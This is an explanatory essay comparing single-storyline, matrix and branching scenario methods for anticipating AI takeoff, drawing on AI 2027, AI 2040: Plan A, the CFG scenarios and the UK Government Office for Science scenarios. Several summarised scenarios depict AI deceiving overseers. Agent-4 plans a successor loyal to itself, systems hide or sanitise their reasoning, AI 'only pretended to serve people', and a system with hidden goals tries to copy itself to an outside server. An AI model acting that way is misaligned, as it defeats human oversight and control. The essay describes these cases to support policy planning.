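# Single-Storyline and Branching Scenarios for Anticipating AI Takeoff

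## What is being compared, and what would count as success?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes, quickly or slowly, from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. To prepare for it, people often write scenarios, which are descriptions of how the future could unfold, with or without a stated probability. Some AI forecasters focus on one detailed story with specific dates. Companies, governments and armed forces more often work with several contrasting futures. Which approach works better depends on the scenario's purpose, and scenario writers disagree about that.

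### AI takeoff and why it is hard to plan for

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares two ways of measuring takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. Decades or centuries count as slow, months or years as moderate, and minutes to days as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles within one. The two measures can give different results because AI's abilities could increase sharply inside a company's laboratory well before there is any effect on the economy.

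People disagree about how fast takeoff will be as well as how to define it. Those who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others think that once AI does most AI research, a feedback loop could squeeze years of progress into months or weeks. Still others expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to slow progress, perhaps for a decade or more, even after AI has taken over the research.

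These differences matter for preparedness, which means having plans, resources and authority in place before an event so that the response is better. A government can watch, learn and adjust during a gradual takeoff, but in a rapid one it will have only what it arranged beforehand. Ordinary reporting cycles are already too slow at times. Sarma and colleagues note that the yearly International AI Safety Report needed two extra updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI was moving faster than the report's schedule.

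Takeoff also has no precedent. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points out that the largest questions about AI have no similar past events to count. In *AI 2027*, the best-known single-story forecast of takeoff, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war, but say that takeoff is even further from any past case.

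The remaining difficulty is that trends may break. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of task AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025 METR estimated this length at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was above the trend. Writing in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues thought the doubling might be speeding up. They expected agents to manage week-long tasks by the late 2020s at the old pace, or perhaps by late 2026 or early 2027 at the faster one. A planner who trusted the old pace could therefore expect such agents a year or more too late.

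Even that would only be a change of pace. A discontinuity is a change too abrupt or too different in kind to foresee by extending past trends, and a fast takeoff would be one. Pierre Wack, who helped found scenario planning at the oil company Shell, held that forecasts tend to fail when people need them most, at the major shifts that make whole strategies obsolete. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that most forecasts assume tomorrow will be much like today, so they do reasonably well as long as that remains true.

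### One example in three formats

An imaginary ministry has to decide whether to set up a team to inspect AI companies. It wants to know how AI progress could go over the next few years.

A single-storyline forecast is one detailed, dated account of events that its authors offer as their best guess or the most likely path. The ministry's version might run like this. In April 2027 AI agents carry out most of the research at one leading company. By October the company is making a year's progress every three months. In February 2028 it has a system that outperforms its best scientists at everything they do, and the government finds out in May. The ministry can now ask precise questions, such as who would have told it earlier. In *The current state of scenario development*, a catalogue of more than two dozen techniques, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) give the expected future its own category,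 as the kind of technique that yields "one and only one scenario". They call it the most plausible scenario because surprises will not change everything, but concede that it rarely happens in full.

A scenario matrix is a set of contrasting futures made by combining the extremes of two or more critical uncertainties. These are factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. The ministry might choose the speed of AI progress and the number of companies at the frontier of AI development.

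| | One company far ahead | Several companies level |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | Far superhuman AI sits in one building within a year. Inspectors need to get into that building fast. | Rivals race, and none wants to stop for tests. Inspectors have to cover all of them at once. |
| Bottlenecks hold progress back | One supplier dominates a slowly improving market. Inspectors have time to learn, but the state depends on the supplier. | Many firms sell narrow products. Existing regulators can do most of the work. |

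People who build a matrix usually don't say which cell is most likely. They use it to look for robust choices, which work acceptably in all or most of the futures considered. Here, a legal right of entry to AI companies is useful, or at least harmless, in all four cells, while a large permanent staff is useful in some and idle in the others.

A branching scenario divides at stated events or decisions into different continuations. The ministry starts from the moment when AI agents do most of the research at one company, and attaches probabilities (invented here) to what follows:

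- Progress speeds up sharply within a year: 40 percent.
  - The company informs the government before it builds the next system: 50 percent, so 20 percent overall.
  - The company keeps quiet: 50 percent, so 20 percent overall.
- Bottlenecks hold progress back: 60 percent overall.

The probability of each ending is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the probabilities of all the endings add up to 100 percent. In a decision tree, as Bishop and colleagues explain, the branches are the planner's choices rather than events that may happen. In a tabletop exercise, people play the actors in a scenario and decide what to do as it unfolds, so their decisions determine the branches. A fork can also serve as a signpost, an observable event agreed in advance as a sign of which future is arriving. "Progress speeds up sharply" would need a number attached to serve as a signpost.

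### Where the formats overlap

Real scenarios rarely use only one format. *AI 2027* follows a single storyline up to a fork, then splits into two endings. In the original ending, the race to build AI continues. The other, in which the leading actors slow down, was added later to show a more hopeful outcome as well. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending.

A scenario matrix can also contain storylines. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), arranges five scenarios along two axes: fast or gradual progress, and centralised or decentralised development. Each scenario splits into two paths, which makes ten endings. CFG tells all five as year-by-year storylines, so a reader who saw only part of the document could mistake it for a single-storyline forecast.

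A dated story need not be a forecast. The team behind *AI 2027* later produced Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list and says is not another prediction. A scenario also need not be a story. Bishop and colleagues distinguish scenarios that describe an end state, such as a day in the life of 2035, from those that describe the chain of events leading to it. A matrix cell can be either. Comparing the formats therefore requires checking how many futures the authors present and whether they call one of them the most likely.

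### Where scenario work comes from

Government agencies in the United States and France began to use scenarios in the 1950s. At RAND, Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of accidental nuclear war to show American military planners that their plans rested on wishful thinking. In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre for long-term studies, and planners used his approach in the national economic plan of 1960 to 1965 and in regional planning. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, traces how both approaches spread to business. In a study begun in 1967, Shell concluded that the oil industry's steady growth could not last until 1985, and it turned to scenarios because conventional forecasts were likely to fail when that trend broke. Other companies followed, especially after the oil shock of 1973. By 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies,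 reported using scenarios, according to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Bradfield, citing the same survey researchers, gives 46 percent for the industrial companies on the list. Malaska (1985), in *Multiple scenario approach and strategic behaviour in European companies*, found similar interest among large firms in Western Europe.

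### Four tests of a scenario

Wide use does not show that scenarios work, and "work" can mean at least four things:

1. Accuracy: did the events in the scenario happen, and at about the stated time?
2. Effect on judgement: did the people who read or used the scenario change what they believed, or how sure they were of it?
3. Effect on action: did an organisation then do something different with its money, staff, rules or plans?
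4. Effect on outcomes: did the organisation fare better than it would have without the scenario?

The two traditions aim at different items on this list. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy. Bradfield distilled the purposes of scenario planning from its many definitions, and they are to understand the causes that drive events, to challenge how leaders think, and to improve decisions and strategy. Accuracy is not among them. An AI forecaster may therefore see a failed prediction as a defect when a company planner would consider it unimportant.

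Accuracy is also easier to check in some formats than in others. Anyone can compare a dated story with what has happened by each date. A matrix that spans a wide range of futures will nearly always contain something close to what happens, so a match proves little, and events that fall outside every cell are more informative. When authors give probabilities, the proper measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so one takeoff cannot show whether 40 percent was the right number.

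An accurate forecast may not persuade anyone. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, to estimate the risk of human extinction. The specialists put the risk from AI much higher. The groups had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words over several months, but their estimates of that risk did not converge, so if either group was right, its accuracy did not persuade the other.

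A scenario can also change people's judgement without making it more accurate. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned transport experts to different scenarios of American freight over 30 years, which could not all come true. The experts became more favourable to an investment if it proved useful in their scenario, and less favourable if it did not.

People may change their judgement without changing what they do. Sarma and colleagues observe that two people who accept identical forecasts may decide differently because they differ in their aims, options and tolerance for risk. Their example is a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation. Even if both believe that takeoff is three years away, the official may want to hold a product back while the investor wants to fund it. The official may also have no legal power to act.

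Finally, action may not improve the outcome. The ministry might be convinced, hire its inspectors and give them the right of entry, but they would be unable to inspect the decisive system if it appeared in another country.

The tests can conflict. Sarma and colleagues stress that forecasts influence the events they describe, by drawing in money and talent or by prompting governments to regulate. If a frightening story about an AI race led governments to stop the race, it would succeed at prompting action but fail on accuracy as a result.

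### Why a good outcome proves little

The last test is whether organisations that used scenarios fared better than they would have without them, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same organisation. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot judge scenario planning by the results of the decisions it produces, because too many other things affect those results.

An organization can do well through luck. If fifty firms use scenarios and then face a shock that one firm in five would get through well by luck alone, about ten of them will do well even if their scenarios were worthless, and their planners will be able to report a success. It is just as easy to mistake useful preparation for failure, because a well-prepared ministry could come out of a very fast takeoff badly damaged and still have avoided something worse.

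Phadnis and colleagues discuss a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits and returns on capital. The scenarios may have helped, or the firms may have used them because they were already successful enough to afford planners.

The usual remedy is to add a comparison group by randomly choosing which of several similar organisations receive scenarios, then following them all until a shock arrives. This is hard to arrange because companies often keep their strategy methods private and planners rarely work the same way from one project to the next. Even Phadnis and colleagues, who set out to measure only judgement, had no comparison group without the scenario workshop, because the agencies hosting the workshops wanted every expert's advice for their own plans.

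The difficulty is even greater for takeoff, which would happen at most once and affect everyone at about the same time, leaving no unaffected ministries to compare against. Evidence about outcomes has to come from other shocks, such as oil crises and epidemics, and it applies to takeoff only to the extent that those shocks resemble it.

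## How is a single-storyline AI forecast made, and why write only one story?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, published a forerunner to it in August 2021. The blog post, *What 2026 looks like*, forecast the development of AI from 2022 to 2026 in the form of a history. He wrote the history of 2022 first, then assumed all of it had come true and wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on for each later year.

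The post came out of a workshop whose plan is described in *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Participants would write plausible future histories, then read each other's and criticize the implausible parts, for example by asking whether the American government would have stepped in by then.

Kokotajlo worked forwards because most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't follow a plan towards a chosen ending. In his history, chatbots are fun but shallow in 2022, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, and AI assistants become useful in 2026. He admitted that he made up many details and sometimes kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected reality to diverge from his story quickly, and wrote that anyone who later held that against him should produce a history from 2021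 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

He planned to continue the story until AI had transformed or ended the world, but he published nothing about the years after 2026. He then worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the sequel.

### What the story depicts

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. China steals a later model in February 2027. By September OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended, and it plans to design a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Researchers find worrying signs but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo, and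 the White House puts officials on a joint oversight committee. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind, and the story splits into two endings at that decision. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, sum up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### How the team built it

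The team began its first draft in January 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

The team also prepared background forecasts on when AI would automate coding, how fast progress would go after that, how much computing power companies would have, what goals AI systems might develop, and how well companies could protect their models. The team worked on the story and the forecasts in parallel for months and edited each in light of the other. The computing figures went straight into the story, but the model of when AI would automate coding served mostly as a check on a date that Kokotajlo already had in mind. He has said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model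 had made 2027 look implausible.

That model starts from METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete. The team extended the trend, then added time for the differences between METR's test tasks and real work at an AI company. A second model covers the takeoff itself, through four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
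| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, far better than the best human | December 2027 |

For each step, the team estimated how long it would take if only humans did the research, then shortened the estimate to account for AI's help. For example, if humans alone would need four years and AI made the research ten times as fast on average, the step would take about five months. The forecast dates therefore depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody could measure for systems that did not yet exist.

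About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the story. Such exercises can reveal where the plot depends on a government or company overlooking an obvious move. More than 100 people commented on the work, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical research. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text in a livelier style.

For the race ending, the team wrote what seemed most plausible at each point. For the slowdown ending, it returned to the fork, kept the misaligned AI and the powerful company, and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a different kind of forecast, one that starts from a desired result and works out how to get there, which is close to what Kokotajlo had warned against in 2021.

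The team's confidence also varies through the story. Up to the end of 2026, the team mostly extends existing trends. For 2027, it gives roughly its median guess of how fast AI would improve, but says the real pace could be up to five times slower or faster, so the year's progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. After October 2027, the team is guessing the strategies of systems more capable than people, a task it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

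### The case for a concrete story

The *AI 2027* team considers most claims about the future too vague to be useful. *AI 2027* says that writing out the whole sequence of events made the team notice questions and connections they had missed, and changed their minds about how likely some possibilities were.

Writing a story can also expose contradictions. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the team's next scenario. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team therefore added, earlier in the story, an emergency programme to develop that technology. It also changed its view of what governments should do first. A list of recommendations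 could have included both the pause and the inspections without anyone noticing that work on the inspections had to start years earlier.

The remaining argument is that people can check dated claims later to see who was right. The team offered prizes for the best rival scenarios so that its critics would have to commit themselves too. Alexander also hoped to influence readers' judgement, writing in *Introducing AI 2027* that the story might make it feel plausible that superintelligence was three to five years away.

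### How likely is a whole story?

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, and none of them affects the others. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 percent.

A reader who finds every step convincing should still expect the story as a whole to fail about eight times in nine.

In a real story, however, the steps affect each other, so we multiply the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, as in the ministry's branching scenario. Kokotajlo's year-by-year method follows this rule.

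A shared cause can make the whole storyline much more likely. Say there is a 75 percent chance that AI can take over most AI research. If it can, each of the ten steps has a 95 percent chance; if it can't, each has a 35 percent chance. Any single step still has an 80 percent chance overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80). But the chance that all ten happen is about 0.75 × 0.95¹⁰, or 45 percent, roughly four times what it would be if the steps were independent.

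Dependence between the steps can also lower the odds. A leaked memo that alarms the public makes the company less likely to be able to continue at full speed. In an extreme case, ten steps that are each 80 percent likely could never all happen, because whenever nine happened the tenth would fail.

A failed step does not always change the ending, either. In the story, AI systems switch in early 2027 from reasoning in readable text to reasoning in long strings of numbers that people can't follow. The team suggests that if this doesn't happen, something else could have the same effect, such as training that teaches the systems to make their written reasoning look harmless. If three routes to the same ending each had an 11 percent chance, and only one of them could happen, the ending would have a 33 percent chance. Some steps have no substitute. If the systems kept reasoning in mostly honest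 English, the team says, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more hopeful.

Some details are unlikely even by the team's own estimates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalls that the team gave the AI's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The whole story, read literally, cannot be more likely than that. A planner therefore needs to know which details the conclusions depend on. If only four of the ten independent steps matter to a decision, their joint chance is 41 percent.

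### Most likely year and median year

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year for an event, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. In AI forecasts, the median can be years later than the mode. This is because the event cannot happen in the past but could still be decades away, which gives the distribution a long tail of later dates.

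Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year for such AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would take until after 2050.

When the team started drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing every date would have taken a lot of work and made little difference to the substance. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from a research institute that studies AI risk, notes that two public forecasting sites also had peaks around 2027 and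 medians in 2031.

Still, the story was faster than most of its writers expected. Alexander told readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one future in five would go faster, but the title doesn't indicate this.

In early 2026, several newspapers mistakenly compared the team's old most likely year with a new median. The AI Futures Project pointed out that this made the change in the team's views look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In July 2026, he put his median for full automation of AI research, a different milestone, at the end of 2028.

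Ord objects that any single number misleads, because people hear a named year as a deadline and will call the forecast discredited when the year passes. He also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

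### Using a story to test a policy

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a different use for single stories, called scenario scrutiny. Unlike scenario planning, it looks for weaknesses in one plan. The project says anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. At every stage the writer asks what happens next, and whether any government or company has an obvious move that would better serve its own interests. If so, the writer has to include that move or explain why it doesn't happen. The project regards failure to write such a story as a serious warning about the policy, and success as only a minimum requirement.

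Liability law is one of the team's examples. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they weren't careless. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but may lose the race to DeepCent if it stops. The law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma, because no court would be left to award damages if Agent-4 took over.

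A supporter of the law could answer that criminals misusing AI are the more likely danger, and that courts would still be working after such an attack. They could also answer that the law might be meant to solve only part of the problem. The team accepts both answers, and says that scenario scrutiny suits grand plans better than modest improvements. For a modest policy, the team suggests asking how much the writer had to change the expected future before the policy made a difference. This check helps because the same person often writes both the policy and the story, and could easily choose a future that suits the policy.

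### A story that recommends

The AI Futures Project then wrote out its own plan in this way, and introduced it in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Four of its six writers had also worked on *AI 2027*. The story starts on a course that would lead to superintelligence in 2030, but governments delay it until 2040. The story assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. Every other country acts in its own interests, and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

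The story centres on a deal between the United States and China that is supposed to work even if each expects the other to cheat. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. The team estimates the tracing would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies keep developing AI, but only up to a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

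The plan also limits how long to wait, because treaties tend to break down and a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might produce dangerous AI after a decade or more. Better hardware would also eventually let more groups train such systems. In case the deal collapses, the countries agree to destroy the data centres they built under it, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. Even this slower path is very fast by ordinary standards. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy roughly doubles every year in the scenario and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

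In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new administration chooses a strategy in 2029. The authors sketch four alternatives to Plan A, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*:

- Plan B: fight China by sabotaging its AI projects, to gain time.
- Plan C: use up America's lead to slow down for a while, roughly as in *AI 2027*'s world but with more awareness of the danger.
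- Plan D: race to superintelligence.
- Plan S: shut down advanced AI development. The authors sympathise with this, but think that it would be hard to agree on and unlikely to last.

Plan A is therefore a branching scenario in outline, but it works out one branch in far more detail than the others. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

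### Objections and replies

The low probability of a whole story matters differently for a plan than for a forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was still the best available. Kokotajlo made a similar point in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, gives a better reply. He argues that a partial or clumsy version of the plan would still help. If he is right, the benefit does not depend on every step going as written, so the chance of that happening matters much less.

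Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of Plan A, objects that readers cannot easily tell which events it endorses and which it includes for realism. Plan A points to a supplement that separates the two. Mowshowitz thinks any single story will have this problem, because its writer has to combine hopes with predictions along one path.

Another objection is that a writer who always picks the likeliest next event leaves out almost all surprises, even though at least one will probably happen. If twenty independent shocks, such as a war over Taiwan or a financial crash, each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 64 percent. Leaving out setbacks also tends to make a story too fast. The team replies that it never expected events to follow the story exactly, and that it told readers where its confidence falls. That is a fair defence of the team's honesty, but the story still gives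 planners no shocks to prepare for.

A single story may also lead readers to neglect other futures. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Advice written for a 2027 takeoff could then be useless or harmful. The AI Futures Project concedes that relying too much on a particular scenario may be the biggest risk of its method, partly because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. Its answer is to write many scenarios with different starting points and forks, and to favour robust choices. But detailed scenarios take a lot of work. Plan A took up most of the group's time for a year, and afterwards the team was unsure whether to start another.

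## How is a scenario matrix made, and what does it say about takeoff?

People making a scenario matrix start with what they cannot predict, whereas someone writing a single storyline repeatedly asks what is most likely to happen next.

### The two-by-two method

The simplest version uses two uncertainties. Suppose the ministry from the first section uses it to plan its inspections of AI companies:

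1. Choose a focal question, which names a decision and a date. The ministry asks what powers and staff its inspectors will need up to 2032.
2. List the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer. The list might include chip supply, public opinion, a war over Taiwan, freely downloadable models, and whether AI can do AI research.
3. Rank the forces by importance and uncertainty. Growing use of AI matters but is hardly in doubt, so it goes into the background of every story. Forces that wouldn't affect the decision drop out. The critical uncertainties remain.
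4. Pick two of these as axes and name their extremes. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses speed and concentration. Progress is fast if automated research leads rapidly to autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if AI levels off into narrower tools. Development is centralised if one actor dominates, and decentralised if several compete.
5. Write a story for each of the four corners, explaining how the world got there. For the fast, centralised corner, the ministry has to say why the leader's rivals fell behind.
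6. Choose signposts that would show which corner is approaching.

The axes should be independent. If the ministry chose the speed of AI progress and the number of jobs lost to AI, it would struggle to write about fast progress with few losses, and its four stories would differ only in how extreme they were.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual standards for the finished stories. Each should be possible (though not necessarily likely), consistent, relevant to the decision, and a challenge to what the organisation expects. The stories should also differ in structure rather than vary one basic forecast. Planners needn't write a story for all four combinations of outcomes. In a simplified version of Shell's work before the 1973 oil crisis, the axes are whether the oil producers stay united and whether the Middle East stays at peace. *Polyscene* develops only two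 of the four combinations, an embargo after a war and renewed growth after the producers fall out. One of the two it leaves out, united producers and peace, was what Shell then expected if nothing surprising happened.

The ministry could use two definitions from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) as signposts. The first is met when AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast, and the second when one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Both are numerical, but outsiders would struggle to observe either, so the ministry would first need a rule that makes companies report them.

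### Morphological analysis and the first British set

Two axes leave out most of the forces on the ministry's list. Morphological analysis keeps more of them by listing every combination of several uncertainties and removing the inconsistent ones. The British Government Office for Science used this method in 2023 for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Two extremes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

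According to the set's successor, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team then tested whether each extreme of one uncertainty could coexist with each extreme of the others. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, making 40 checks. Each combination that fails rules out eight of the 32 futures. For instance, if the experts had decided that very unsafe AI could not also be very widely used, they would have removed all eight futures with both features.

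Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the project. The team then wrote full stories and scored each from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, so the final scenarios are not all at the extremes. "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for example, scores 4 for capability, 1 for access, 5 for safety, 3 for use and 1 for cooperation. In this scenario, a few technology companies sell reliable but fairly narrow systems that take over many people's work.

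### How CFG reached ten endings

CFG used morphological analysis too. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) call the study's two axes "not precisely defined" and offer them only as a guide to how the finished scenarios relate to each other.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and set aside those that were mainly causes or effects of others. That left nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether developers have a reliable way to make AI share their goals even when people can no longer check its work. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have agreed on binding limits on AI development. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

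The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that could not go together. If one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, for example, the leading American company can hardly be less than a year ahead of its leading Chinese rival, unless countries have pooled their efforts. The team also dropped some combinations it considered possible but less useful to policymakers. It sorted the rest into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year, and asked 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for comments.

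Some drafts began in the same way, so the team gave them a shared opening up to the event that separated them. This is how the study came to have five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | Shared story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A shortage of good training data slows progress | A Bright Winter: AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool | Decentralised Mayhem: hackers exploit a freely downloadable model |
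| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | The Agent Economy: digital workers drive growth at workers' expense | Silicon Blackmail: even governments can't challenge the companies |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia: progress continues under control | Unstable Pause: competition starts again |
| Arms Race | The American and Chinese governments back rival projects | Hot War: the two countries attack each other's data centres | Multipolar World: a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce |
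| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | The Cognitive Revolution: AI brings abundance and takes on much of government | Loss of Control: AI only pretended to serve people |

In Plateau, the fork is the result of a huge training run that one company starts in 2027. The run disappoints in the first ending and succeeds in the second. For Arms Race, the team had assumed that such a race would lead to open conflict, but some experts commented that they thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the team wrote both endings.

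Take-off shows how a bottleneck can slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. By mid-2026 in the story, agents have doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because the companies lack the computing power to run more experiments. In 2027 the agents triple the pace of research at the leading companies, and by September people can no longer follow most of it. As in *AI 2027*, some researchers suspect that the systems are only pretending to be well behaved. CFG's story runs to 2032.

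### The British revision of June 2026

The Government Office for Science rewrote its scenarios in 2026 and raised the number of uncertainties to six. It separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without it replacing many workers. It also grouped the new scenarios by whether progress in AI capabilities has slowed, continued at roughly its current pace, or taken off by 2030.

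| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the authors thought plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond mid-2026 systems, which write nearly all code but still struggle with open-ended tasks. On the middle trajectory, AI matches an average person at most mental tasks and can complete some projects that would take an expert a month.

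In the Take-Off scenario, automated research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. A partnership between the American government and leading companies controls the best systems. Britain and other close intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety to stay competitive.

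The leading system acquired hidden goals during training. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incident looks isolated and the fixes appear to work. By 2030 the system controls critical infrastructure, and people approve recommendations they barely understand. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels. The plot resembles that of *AI 2027* but takes place about two years later.

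Take-Off is also the set's only account of a takeoff before 2030. The 2023 set had two scenarios with the top capability score, one in which unsafe systems were open to everyone and another in which a few companies controlled much safer systems. The Office merged the two because they overlapped, so its current set has no fast takeoff in which AI stays under control or several countries share the lead. The British set therefore offers less variety on takeoff than *AI 2027*, which has two endings. But the Office publishes the three trajectories separately, so a department could write its own version of a takeoff.

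The slower scenarios don't rule out takeoff after 2030. In Transformation Economy, companies may be about to fully automate AI research. In Slow Burn, a new design could bring a breakthrough after years of modest progress have led institutions to expect more of the same.

### Testing a policy against several futures

The main argument for the format is that people rarely question the future they expect. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote its scenarios partly for European policymakers who assumed that life with AI would go on much as before. *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* points out that even CFG's slowest scenarios bring major social change.

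A set also allows stress-testing. As the Government Office for Science describes it, officials place a policy in each scenario and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. Suppose the ministry is British and wants to test its legal right to enter AI companies:

- In Slow Burn, AI changes slowly enough for the inspectors to learn as they go.
- In Open Frontier, companies in many countries supply AI, and the inspectors can enter only those with premises in Britain.
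- In Augmented Growth, allies agree safety standards but can't easily confirm that others follow them, so trained inspectors are in demand.
- In Transformation Economy, two American companies develop the leading systems, and Britain depends on them.
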